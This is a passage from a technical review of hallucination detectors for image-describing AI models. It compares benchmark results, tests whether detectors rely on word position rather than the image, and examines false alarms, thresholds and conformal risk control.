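| TÜRKSAT | Classifiers trained on judges' probabilities | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Champ | Probes and adapted models | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Caml | Classifiers on an unmodified model's hidden states | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CPS Lab | Linear probe on an unmodified model | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
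| Marking nothing | Baseline | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The ranking resembles HalluWord's, with systems built on trained judges ahead of probes. But the teams used models of different sizes and different training methods, so the comparison is not controlled. Caml and CPS Lab both read hidden states from an unmodified Qwen model, yet their scores differ more on both correlation measures than those of Caml and Vroom-Vroom.

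Vázquez and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact ranks. They repeatedly resampled the test answers and ranked the systems each time. TÜRKSAT came first in English on labelled correlation, but the 95% interval for its rank runs from 1 to 10. Even in Chinese, where the rankings were most stable, Vroom-Vroom's interval runs from 1 to 6.

These intervals probably overstate the uncertainty. For the baseline that marks nothing, the English score is the share of the 1,201 answers in which the annotators marked nothing, about 15.5%. Resampling 1,201 separate answers would put this share between roughly 13% and 18%. The reported interval is 3% to 30%, which suggests that the procedure drew much smaller samples or resampled related answers in groups. Under either calculation, TÜRKSAT's lead over second place in English (0.433 against 0.425) is small enough to be due to chance. Its lead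 over tenth place, at 0.324, probably reflects a real difference.

### Credit for marking nothing

A system gets a full score for an answer if neither it nor the annotators marked anything. If only one of the two marked something, the system gets 0. A system that never marks anything therefore scores 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese. *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing* (Srinivas Harish, 2026), which Vázquez and colleagues cite for its discussion of the metrics, criticizes this way of scoring.

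The size of the credit depends on where the text comes from. The table shows correlation scores for the baseline and for the committee in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*.

| Source of the text | Marking nothing, English | Vroom-Vroom, English | Marking nothing, Chinese | Vroom-Vroom, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.013 | 0.684 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Model output, pre-selected | 0.162 | 0.474 | 0.264 | 0.543 |
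| Model output, chosen at random | 0.296 | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.599 |

Vroom-Vroom's lead over the baseline in English shrinks from 0.67 on human-written answers to 0.14 on random model output. The random output is the closest to ordinary use, although its questions are still unusually hard. On the random Chinese output, TÜRKSAT's labelled correlation is 0.487, barely above the 0.480 a detector would get by marking nothing.

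The credit also distorts comparisons between languages. The best overlap was 0.534 in Chinese and 0.486 in English, which makes Chinese look easier. But if the two leading systems correctly left every clean answer unmarked, their average overlap on the remaining answers would be 0.37 in Chinese and 0.39 in English.

Most systems mark too few answers. Annotators found no error in 18.5% of the test answers, while the systems left 34.9% unmarked on average. An unmarked answer with an error scores 0, so marking too few lowers their overall scores. The three measures do not show how often a system correctly leaves an answer unmarked, and Vázquez and colleagues suggest adding a measure that does.

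### Stronger models make errors that are harder to find

The models that wrote the descriptions in HalluWord and SHROOM-Visions are mostly small, but HalDec-Bench includes captions from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models of late 2025. Annotators labelled each caption sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, and Saito and colleagues left out the unknown ones. They gave each detector the image and one sentence at a time, and asked for a correctness score from 0 to 100.

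The table shows AUROC for some of the 21 detectors. Each column covers one model that wrote captions, and ShareGPT is a captioning model from 2023.

| Detector | ShareGPT | Llama 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 53.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 79.3% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 50.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1% | 64.7% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% |
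| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 78.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 83.0% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |

BLIP, a small model that scores how well an image and a text match, scored close to chance throughout. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be sensitive to how a sentence combines its parts, did no better. The strong judges did well on ShareGPT's captions and much worse on captions from newer models. No detector scored above 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

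Strong models also make fewer errors. About 27% of ShareGPT's sentences are wrong, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's and 7.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so rarity alone cannot explain its fall. In HalluWord, rarer errors lowered OmniDetect's F1 but hardly changed its AUROC. F1 fell from 78.9% on LLaVA's answers to 64.5% on those of GLM-4.6V-Flash, which makes fewer than half as many errors, while AUROC went from 96.4% to 95.8%. In HalDec-Bench, the strong models' errors seem to be harder to detect as well as rarer.

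Wrong labels may exaggerate the effect. Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentences from several models and found 97% of the labels correct. If 3% of the labels for GPT-5's 2,228 sentences are wrong, about 67 sentences are mislabelled, compared with only about 145 sentences labelled as incorrect. The small number of errors also makes the AUROC figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro uncertain by roughly five points either way.

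The same detectors score far higher on older tests. GPT-5-mini reached an AUROC of 94.6% on FOIL's swapped nouns and 85.4% on InstructBLIP's errors in M-HalDetect, but 69.7% on GPT-4o's captions. Gemma 3 27B fell further, from 91.8% on FOIL to 61.1% on GPT-4o's captions. A high score on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will detect a current model's errors.

Judges also have particular trouble checking their own captions. Gemini 3 Pro was 4.6 to 8.4 points better than GPT-5 at checking captions from Llama 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but 6.2 points worse on its own captions. GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own incorrect sentences than to Llama 4's. In a larger comparison that added captions from Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, detectors again did unusually badly on text they had written.

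This is better evidence of shared mistakes than FaithScore's verifier tests, because AUROC directly measures whether a judge ranks wrong sentences below correct ones. The evidence is less clear for GPT-5, because it trailed Gemini 3 Pro by more on GPT-4o's captions (8.4 points) than on its own (6.0 points).

Combining judges helps a little. Averaging the scores of GPT-5-mini and the smaller Llama 4 model raised AUROC on GPT-4o's captions to 73.9%, 4.2 points above the better of the two judges alone. On Gemini 3 Pro's captions, the gain was 1.7 points. Asking the same Llama 4 model to reason through its answer ten times and averaging the scores added 2.3 to 3.9 points over reasoning once, across six captioning models. Reasoning before scoring gave mixed results for GPT-4.1-mini.

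Even a weak detector can be useful if it only has to pick out the safest sentences. The smaller Llama 4 model had an AUROC of 67.8% on GPT-4o's captions. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences it scored highest, the share of wrong sentences fell from about 8% to 5%. This may be worthwhile for cleaning training data, where most of the text can be discarded, but it would be a poor way to check a description someone wants to read in full.

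None of the three tests pairs the newest judges with captions from the newest models. HalluWord tests GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, but on answers from small models. HalDec-Bench has the harder captions, but its strongest detectors date from 2025. Newer judges probably do better on those captions, but it is unknown whether they can also detect the errors that newer captioning models make.

### Which kinds of error get through

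Results on counting seem to differ across the three tests. In HalluWord, every detector did best on questions about counting and reading text. OmniDetect's F1 was 80.3% for counting and 80.7% for text, compared with 59.0% for size and 60.3% for shape. Results on SHROOM-Visions are similar. The table shows F1 for finding passages with each type of error, averaged over the four languages.

| Type of error | Best entry in each language | Average entry |
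|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | 61% | 31% |
| Misread text | 52% | 20% |
| Mischaracterization | 34% | 12% |
| Invention | 32% | 13% |
| Other | 18% | 3% |

In HalDec-Bench, however, wrong numbers are among the hardest errors to detect. Saito and colleagues averaged the correctness scores that detectors gave to each type of incorrect sentence. Sentences with a wrong direction or number scored highest, so the detectors were most likely to accept them.

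The difference probably arises because a question about how many cars there are makes it obvious which word in the answer to check. A caption may mention three people in the background of a photograph of a sculpture, and nothing points the detector to "three". Miscounts are also easy to mark precisely, because the error is usually a single word. An invented object may take up a whole phrase, and a detector can lose points for choosing different boundaries from the labelled ones. Invented objects may therefore look harder to detect in SHROOM-Visions than they are for a reader who only wants to know whether the sentence is wrong.

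HalDec-Bench's measure has its own limitation because it uses only incorrect sentences. If detectors give high scores to any sentence that mentions a direction, they would look bad on this type even if they ranked incorrect sentences slightly lower than correct ones.

HalluWord's low scores for size and shape should also be interpreted carefully because its categories describe the question, not the error. One question in the size category asks what the taller bottle contains, so a wrong answer names the wrong drink. The detector has to identify the taller bottle before it can check the contents. With shape questions, the difficulty is deciding when a loose description becomes a hallucination. For example, the models' answers for the top of a door frame included "oval", "circular", "arch" and "semicircular arch".

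Wrong attributes are a greater practical concern because they are the most frequent type of error for many of the captioning models in HalDec-Bench, which counts actions as attributes. One caption mentions an object that is there but gets the action wrong, saying that a person in the background is "holding" a glass of white wine. In another, GPT-4o wrote that two people were looking in the same direction when they were not. A detector that only checks whether each object is present would accept such sentences because they name the right objects.

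Finding which words are wrong is even harder. Saito and colleagues gave four models a sentence, told them it contained an error and asked them to mark it. They counted a marked passage as correct if it overlapped with the annotators' passage by at least 30%. For the best model, Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters, only 24.2% of marked passages were correct, and the average overlap was 19.6%. Some of these failures may be because it is unclear where an error starts and ends.

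## Do detectors look at the image or guess from the text?

The bakery description mentions the woman by the door last, so a rule that flags the last object in every description would catch this error without using the photograph. Chen and colleagues tested how much of real detectors' success could come from a shortcut like this. They ran seven detectors on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs, with labels from CHAIR. Two of the detectors, negative log-likelihood and entropy, use only output probabilities. The other five (Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and the Prelim Attention Score, or PAS) use hidden states or attention.

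### A detector that only counts tokens

The token-position baseline scores an object by the position of its first token in the caption. If "bicycle" is token 12 and "woman" is token 36, their scores are 12 and 36, so "woman" is rated more likely to be hallucinated. A normalised version divides the position by the caption's length, so in a 40-token caption the scores become 0.3 and 0.9. This version needs the finished caption, so it can't score words while the model is writing.

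The table shows AUROC for four of the models and the average over all six.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 72.2% | 81.1% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 70.3% |
| Entropy | 73.6% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Internal Confidence | 74.8% | 88.1% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| Contextual Lens | 82.3% | 86.7% | 67.4% | 53.9% | 73.2% |
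| GLSim | 82.8% | 86.3% | 64.7% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| SVAR | 81.4% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| PAS | 83.4% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Position | 83.2% | 88.5% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 79.7% |
| Normalised position | 84.6% | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.7% | 80.5% |

On average, position alone is only 1.6 points behind the best detector. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, normalised position beats all seven detectors on both AUROC and AUPRC. But on Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR leads it by 5 points on AUROC and 11 on AUPRC, and GLSim has a similar lead on Gemma 4. A study that tests only LLaVA can therefore make a detector look good when it does no better than counting tokens.

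Similar accuracy does not prove that the detectors use position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores from Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all correlated with position at 0.70 or higher, compared with at most 0.43 for the other three. But two scores can correlate because both respond to real hallucinations. To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues moved the same word to a different position.

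### Removing the earlier sentences

The researchers took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, deleted all the earlier sentences, and scored the objects again. Deletion moves an object's name closer to the start of the text, but it also removes what the earlier sentences described. So in a second version, they replaced each earlier sentence with one of similar length that would fit almost any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This changes the content but leaves the object's name in roughly the same place.

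The part of the change that comes from position is, in effect:

position share = (fall after deletion − fall after replacement) ÷ fall after deletion

If deletion lowers a risk score by 1.0 and replacement lowers it by 0.33, position accounts for 67% of the fall. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the fall in Contextual Lens, 67% in GLSim, 93% in SVAR and 98% in PAS. Internal Confidence did not depend on position because it uses only the image tokens. The probability-based scores mostly rose instead, probably because a word is less expected without the text that led up to it.

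These percentages measure changes in the scores of late words, so they do not mean that 98% of PAS's accuracy comes from position. The result for PAS follows largely from its formula, because deleting the earlier text removes most of the attention that PAS adds up. SVAR has a related problem, because a shorter text takes less attention away from the image. GLSim's 67% is more surprising, because its formula does not include the length of the text.

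Position had a weaker direct effect in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, although SVAR and PAS still responded to it. The same detector can therefore use different information in different models.

### Replacing the photograph with a blank image

Chen and colleagues also computed the scores with a plain grey image in place of each photograph, keeping the captions and labels the same. A detector that relies on the photograph should then do no better than guessing, which gives an AUPRC of 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

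Negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to or below this level. Contextual Lens and GLSim ended slightly above it, while SVAR and PAS barely changed. SVAR measures attention to the image, yet it separated real from hallucinated objects almost as well when the image was empty. This is probably because attention to the image tokens falls as the caption gets longer, whatever the image contains.

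SVAR and PAS also kept most of their performance without the image on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. On some newer models, removing the image did have an effect: it changed the results of SVAR on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and of PAS on InternVL2. However, SVAR was less sensitive to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on the older Qwen3-VL-8B, so sensitivity does not increase with every release.

A detector can pass this test and still detect hallucinations poorly. Negative log-likelihood and entropy depend strongly on the image, but they have the lowest average AUROCs of the seven detectors. Internal Confidence was almost certain to pass because the image is its only input.

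The grey image can also help sort hallucinations by cause. Chen and colleagues called a hallucination language-based if the model still predicted the same word after the same text when the image was blank. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, detectors that use internal signals beat probability-based detectors on these errors by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On the remaining errors, which depend more on the image, the probability-based detectors did about as well as the best of the others and beat some by up to 11 points.

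Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers divided the errors. The model probably assigns a high likelihood to any word it would predict even without the photograph, so likelihood is bound to miss many language-based errors. Still, the results give little reason to expect internal signals to be especially good at catching visual mistakes.

### Why late words are more often wrong

One explanation for why the later part of a caption contains more mistakes is the language prior, which makes the model more likely to mention objects related to those it has already mentioned. Another is that models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later.

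Chen and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things before the prominent objects. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions. This suggests that errors occur where a model describes objects that are hard to see, although asking for barely visible details may also encourage a model to invent some.

With this prompt, position did no better than the probability-based scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and SVAR and PAS were close to chance. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim did better than SVAR and PAS. The comparison used only objects that appeared in both the original and the reordered captions of a photograph, so a different choice of objects cannot explain the drop.

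In the bakery description, the model mentions the dog, the bicycle and the loaves before the woman, who is the only one of the four not in the image. A rule that treats later objects as more likely to be hallucinated ranks her highest, for an AUROC of 100%. If the model had mentioned her first, the same rule would rank her lowest, and the AUROC would be 0%.

The effect was largest for InstructBLIP and the two LLaVA models and smaller for the other three. A prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first had the opposite effect. Normalised position then averaged an AUROC of 81.8%, about the same as the best detector, PAS, at 81.7%. LLaVA-1.5-7B has the same figures for this prompt as for the original, so either its captions didn't change or there is an error in the table. The two averages are still about equal without that model.

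Position was also less useful on Objects365, which has many more object categories than COCO. Position's average AUROC there was 66.0%, compared with 71.4% for GLSim. For Qwen3-VL, position reached only 56.8% while SVAR reached 71.5%, so SVAR must have used something other than position. This is some of the best evidence in the study that attention can carry information about hallucination beyond how late a word appears.

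### Combining the detectors

Chen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on scores from 5,000 other COCO photographs, adding the detectors in groups. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Scores included | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| Adding SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim | 61% |
| Adding Internal Confidence | 66% |
| Adding negative log-likelihood and entropy | 71% |

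SVAR and PAS add very little once the classifier has the word's position. The probability-based scores are weak alone but still add five points at the end, because they detect some errors that the others miss. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, however, SVAR and PAS improve substantially on position, and the probability-based scores help less.

Unlike the individual detectors, the combined one needs labelled examples for training. Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on captions that mention objects in the usual order, and position is one of its inputs. It would therefore probably lose some of its advantage if the prompt changed that order.

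### How far text alone gets

Two teams in SHROOM-Visions, USP and L1cache, entered detectors that did not use the image. According to Vázquez and colleagues, both trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual, text-only language model, to mark hallucinated passages. The table shows how well the detectors' marks correlated with the annotators' marks.

| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Marking nothing | 0.155 | 0.255 |
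| USP (text only) | 0.346 | 0.422 |
| L1cache (text only) | 0.374 | 0.411 |
| Best system | 0.554 | 0.608 |

In both languages, the text-only systems achieved about half of the best system's gain over marking nothing. L1cache scored slightly higher in English than SKstars, which scored 0.364 using a 72-billion-parameter judge and the photograph. But SKstars had higher overlap (0.315 compared with 0.262), so the image may have helped it find the right passages.

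Text may be unusually informative in this competition because the same five models wrote the training answers and most of the test answers. A classifier can learn which phrases these models tend to get wrong. The human-written answers, which appear only in the test set, also contain deliberate errors that may stand out in the text.

These results show that a correlation of about 0.35 in English is not evidence that a system checks the image. CPS Lab's linear probe on Qwen3-VL, for example, scored only 0.311 in English, although the model's hidden states could contain information from the image. The results do not show that the best systems ignore the image, because a system that compares every claim with the photograph could reach the same correct answers as a text classifier for a different reason.

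### Judges and opening sentences

Judges that receive the image can also favour certain kinds of text. In HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues showed judges one sentence of a caption at a time. On average, GPT-4o and Llama 4 gave higher correctness scores to sentences from near the beginning of the caption. This was true of both correct and incorrect sentences. The researchers show the effect only in a graph, without giving its size.

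The judges cannot see each sentence's position, so they must be responding to its content or style. Opening sentences often give a general overview, such as "The image shows a street outside a bakery." Saito and colleagues suggest that judges prefer such sentences because they are common in training data. Alternatively, the errors in opening sentences may be milder or harder to notice.

The preference has some basis, because first sentences are wrong less often. For the captioning models in HalDec-Bench, errors are most frequent in the second to fourth sentences and less common after the sixth. The last sentences of a long caption often sum up the scene and contain few details that could be wrong. A detector that simply gives later text a higher risk score would therefore make mistakes on these captions, even though that rule works well for objects in LLaVA's captions.

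Saito and colleagues also measured the likelihood Llama 4 assigned to each sentence when paired with a random photograph. Incorrect sentences had a higher likelihood than correct ones, and the trend was similar with the right photograph. Likelihood-based detectors rely on the opposite pattern. A judge that accepted whatever sounded plausible would do worse than guessing on these sentences. Llama 4 did well on ShareGPT's captions, so it must have used more than plausibility.

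Giving a judge the earlier sentences as context did not clearly help. GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose from 81.5% to 82.6% on ShareGPT's captions but fell from 81.1% to 79.5% on those of CogVLM, another captioning model. For the smaller Llama 4 model, AUROC on CogVLM's captions fell from 77.2% to 73.5%, partly because the judge more often returned answers in the wrong format.

### Are text cues legitimate evidence?

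A detector estimates how likely a statement is to be wrong, and text can help with that. If 30% of the objects mentioned in closing sentences are hallucinated but only 5% of those in opening sentences are, an object's position is useful evidence. Someone who checks thousands of captions from one model with one fixed prompt may reasonably want a detector that uses position. HaloProbe does so explicitly by estimating the effect of position in a separate network.

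A text-only detector scores a description the same way whatever the photograph shows. Suppose two bakery photographs have the same description, which mentions a woman by the door, but only one photograph shows her. The detector gives "woman" the same score both times, so it cannot tell the correct description from the wrong one. It also becomes unreliable when a new prompt or model changes where errors occur. Good performance on ordinary captions does not rule out either problem.

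Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers report a position baseline and test whether their detectors respond to the image. A reordered description provides a third control.

| Control | Sign of reliance on text | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same words by position alone | The detector is no better than the baseline | Two methods can be equally accurate for different reasons |
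| Compute the scores again with a blank image | Performance stays well above guessing | A detector can depend on the image and still misread it |
| Ask for small objects first and compare the objects in both captions | Performance falls towards guessing | The new prompt may not change the order much, or may cause new kinds of error |

A blank image is also unlike anything a model normally receives, so a fall in performance may be partly due to the strange input. Pairing the text with another real photograph, as Saito and colleagues did in their likelihood test, avoids this problem. VAUQ makes a related comparison by hiding only the most important parts of the image, but it uses the comparison to calculate the score itself.

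For trained detectors and judges, a text-only classifier trained on the same labels is a stronger baseline than position, because it can also learn from wording. The training and test data should also not share photographs. Otherwise, a detector could learn from one answer that a bicycle is red and mark "green" as wrong in another answer about the same photograph, without using the image. When Kulakov and colleagues set aside part of the SHROOM-Visions training data for testing, they kept all answers about an image on the same side of the split. They also removed training answers in other languages that shared an image with a test item.

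## Why do detectors flag statements that are true?

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. How far a user can trust its warnings depends on how often the describing model is wrong:

share of flags that are right = r × p ÷ [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here r is the recall (0.8), f is the false-alarm rate (0.1) and p is the share of sentences hallucinated. The table applies the formula to error rates that Saito and colleagues measured for five captioning models in HalDec-Bench.

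| Captioning model | Hallucinated sentences | Errors caught per 1,000 sentences | Correct sentences flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 213 | 73 | 74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 153 | 81 | 65% |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 118 | 85 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 66 | 92 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 52 | 94 | 36% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but GPT-5's captions contain fewer errors to find and more correct sentences to flag by mistake. A person who checks every flag would read about 1.8 correct sentences for each real error in GPT-5's captions, compared with 0.3 in ShareGPT's. For 74% of the flags on GPT-5's captions to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.9%.

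Real detectors do worse than this, because the errors of strong models are also harder to detect. The best judge of GPT-5's captions in HalDec-Bench had an AUROC of 75.8%. If its scores for correct and hallucinated sentences formed two bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 44% of the correct sentences to catch 80% of the hallucinated ones. Only 11% of the flagged sentences would then contain hallucinations. This is a rough estimate, since some judges' scores cluster near 0 and 100.

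HalluWord allows a more direct comparison of false alarms. Shi and colleagues report each detector's accuracy and recall, which, together with the share of hallucinated words, determine its false-alarm rate. On LLaVA-1.5's answers, three very different detectors each find about 77% of the hallucinated words.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, an uncertainty score | 76.9% | 53% | 21% |
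| CPS-Conv1D, a trained probe | 76.9% | 9% | 61% |
| OmniDetect, a trained judge | 77.4% | 3.5% | 80% |

At almost the same recall, the uncertainty score flags about 15 times as many correct words as the trained judge.

### Where false alarms come from

Published tests rarely sort false alarms by cause, so most of the evidence for individual causes is indirect.

Scores based on token probabilities penalise words that have good synonyms. If a model recognises a bicycle but divides its probability equally between "bicycle", "bike", "cycle" and "two-wheeler", the word it chooses gets a probability of only 25%, the same as a colour guessed from four options. Semantic entropy avoids this problem, but scores based on a model's internal signals may share it. For example, "skier" scored higher than "person" on image patches showing people.

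Detectors that check the image can miss small or partly hidden objects. OmniDetect shrinks any image above about one million pixels. A 12-megapixel photograph is then less than a third of its original width, and a bicycle bell 30 pixels wide covers only 9. The detector may miss the bell and flag a description that correctly mentions it.

Test results probably understate how often detectors flag true statements. In HalDec-Bench, annotators label a sentence "unknown" if it describes something too small to recognise, and Saito and colleagues exclude those sentences. In POPE, some objects count as absent only because annotators overlooked them, so a detector that rejects a true mention of one is scored as having found a hallucination.

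A detector biased toward typical content has difficulty with statements that are true but unusual. SHEEP takes some of its photographs from VISaGE, a dataset of objects with atypical properties, such as three-legged cats. Mickus and colleagues told their human writers that such images can lead a model to describe the most probable situation, such as a cat with four legs. A detector with the same bias might reject a correct statement that the cat has three legs and accept the claim that it has four.

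This evidence is about models that write descriptions. Park and colleagues' tests with ViLP give more direct evidence about detectors. On images that contradict common knowledge, entropy did slightly worse than guessing, so a right answer was slightly more likely than a wrong one to get the higher risk score.

Other false alarms occur when a tool has no category for an object. An object detector limited to COCO's 80 categories cannot report bread. If a checking system treats "not found" as "absent", it will flag every mention of the bakery's loaves, however clearly they appear in the window.

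Open-vocabulary object detectors can be given the name of any object, but they can still miss objects that are in the image. Saito and colleagues tested UniHD, which uses such a detector, on GPT-4o's captions. UniHD had an AUROC of 62.6%, compared with 66.1% for Qwen2.5 32B and 67.7% for the smaller Llama 4 model, neither of which used tools. AUROC doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, so this result shows only that the tools did not make UniHD more reliable overall than these two models.

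Detectors can also flag a true word because it comes late in a long caption. HaloProbe considers a word's position, so it can accept an early mention of a real object and reject a late one with the same internal signals. VLM judges such as GPT-4o also tended to give later sentences lower scores, whether or not the sentences were correct.

### When the labelling rule decides

Whether a flag counts as a false alarm can depend on the labelling rule. For example, a model might write "The loaves in the window seem to be made with rye flour" when the baker did use rye but nothing in the photograph shows it. The table shows how flagging this claim would probably be scored on three datasets.

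| Dataset | Rule | Label for "rye" | Result for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHEEP | Mark factual claims that the image cannot confirm | Hallucinated | Correct flag |
| HalDec-Bench | Set aside sentences whose correctness annotators cannot determine | Unknown | Not counted |
| HalluWord | Do not mark a detail merely because it is hard to verify | Correct | False alarm |

Mickus and colleagues gave annotators a similar example in their guidelines. Calling an ordinary tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination, but naming Paris is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is visible. The guidelines exempt hedging phrases, so annotators would leave "seem to be" unmarked. They would still judge the claim that follows, and would mark "rye" even with a hedge before it.

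HalDec-Bench's "unknown" label also covers things a photograph cannot show, such as a smell or the wind. A detector that flagged every mention of the smell of fresh bread would not score lower on this test, but it could annoy a user.

It is less certain whether HalluWord would count "rye" as a hallucination. Shi and colleagues define hallucinated words as those whose content contradicts the visual evidence or is unsupported by it, which could include "rye". But they instructed the two annotating models not to mark a word as hallucinated only because it is hard to verify. They asked the prompted judges in their comparison to identify content that contradicts the image or adds "unsupported details", without mentioning that exception. Some of the judges' false alarms may therefore come from following their instructions.

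Disagreement between annotators can also hide false alarms. Under the overlap measure that Vázquez and colleagues use in SHROOM-Visions, a detector can get full credit for flagging something that two out of three annotators accepted.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

A detector flags a statement when its score crosses a threshold, and a threshold chosen for one model can work badly on another. Shi and colleagues chose a threshold for token likelihood using LLaVA-1.5's answers and applied it unchanged to the other models. The false-alarm rates and shares of correct flags below are calculated from their reported results.

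| Model being checked | Hallucinated words found | Correct words flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 30% | 16% | 11% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37% | 13% | 17% |

On InternVL3.5, the threshold causes far fewer false alarms but misses most errors, probably because this model gives most words high probabilities. On Qwen3.5, recall barely changes and the false-alarm rate falls, but the flags are still much less reliable than on LLaVA because hallucinated words are less than half as common.

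Mickus and colleagues tested a similar transfer with their version of HalluShift++, which uses the internal signals of LLaVA-NeXT. Choosing the threshold on human-written text, or on any of the other four models' outputs, raised F1 by 4 to 8 points on every source. Choosing it on LLaVA-NeXT's own outputs lowered F1 by about one point. They attribute this to a bias that arises when the same model writes the text and supplies the signals. However, F1 also fell slightly on LLaVA-NeXT's own text, so a mismatch between models cannot fully explain the result. The scoring may also have contributed, because the threshold separated only hallucinated from correct tokens, while F1 also depended on the type of error.

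A detector's recall can also be misleading when its false-alarm rate changes too. HalluShift++ found a larger share of the hallucinated tokens in SHEEP's human-written text than in randomly chosen model output. But the reported accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged more of the correct tokens, about 49% in the human-written text compared with 34% in the model output. Part of the higher recall therefore came from flagging more tokens overall, whether or not they were hallucinated.

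A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often statements are wrong, so that half of the statements it gives a 50% probability of being hallucinated really are. It can lose this calibration when the error rate changes. Suppose a detector is calibrated on ShareGPT's captions, where 26.6% of sentences are wrong. A score of 50% then means that the evidence multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.8. If the same evidence is just as informative on GPT-5's captions, where 6.5% of sentences are wrong, the probability should be only 16%. Correcting the scores this way requires some labelled examples to estimate the new model's error rate.

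Even with well-calibrated scores, the right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Flagging a statement is worthwhile if:

probability of hallucination > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

The threshold should be 20% if a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

Under the scoring in SHROOM-Visions, the threshold for marking an answer is much higher. Marking a correct answer loses a full point, while marking an answer that contains an error typically earns an overlap score of only about 0.4. Marking therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of an error is above 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%. This may help explain why most systems marked too few answers.

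AUROC does not reflect the chosen threshold or the model's error rate, so many of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its AUROC is high. OmniDetect's AUROC is 96.4% on LLaVA-1.5's answers and 96.6% on InternVL3.5's. At the threshold that Shi and colleagues chose, about 20% of its flags are wrong on LLaVA and 29% on InternVL3.5. It flags only about 2% of InternVL3.5's correct words, but correct words are so common that these false alarms make up a large share of its flags.

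### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps a chosen kind of error below a limit. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, apply it to descriptions of images. Their system splits a description into claims, scores each one and deletes those with low scores. The better of their two scores comes from asking the describing model whether the claim is true:

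score = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

The risk of a description is the share of the remaining claims that are false:

risk = false claims kept ÷ all claims kept

The bakery description has three false claims out of ten, so its risk is 30%. If we delete the four most suspicious claims, using the detector scores from the earlier scoring example, one of the remaining six is false, a risk of 17%. Deleting two more brings the risk to 0. The description then mentions only a bakery with loaves in the window, a bicycle and a dog. The deletions also removed three true claims: that the dog has three legs, that it lies on the pavement, and that the bicycle leans against the wall.

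To choose the threshold, the method averages the risk over n labelled descriptions and adds a safety margin for chance:

margin = √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

Here δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 400 descriptions and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.4 percentage points. For a limit of 10%, the average risk on the labelled descriptions must therefore be at most 4.6%. The method picks the least strict threshold that meets this condition.

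Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Atabuzzaman and colleagues correct for up to 20,000 thresholds, which raises the guaranteed limit on average risk for new descriptions from 10% to 17%. This limit holds with a probability of at least 90%.

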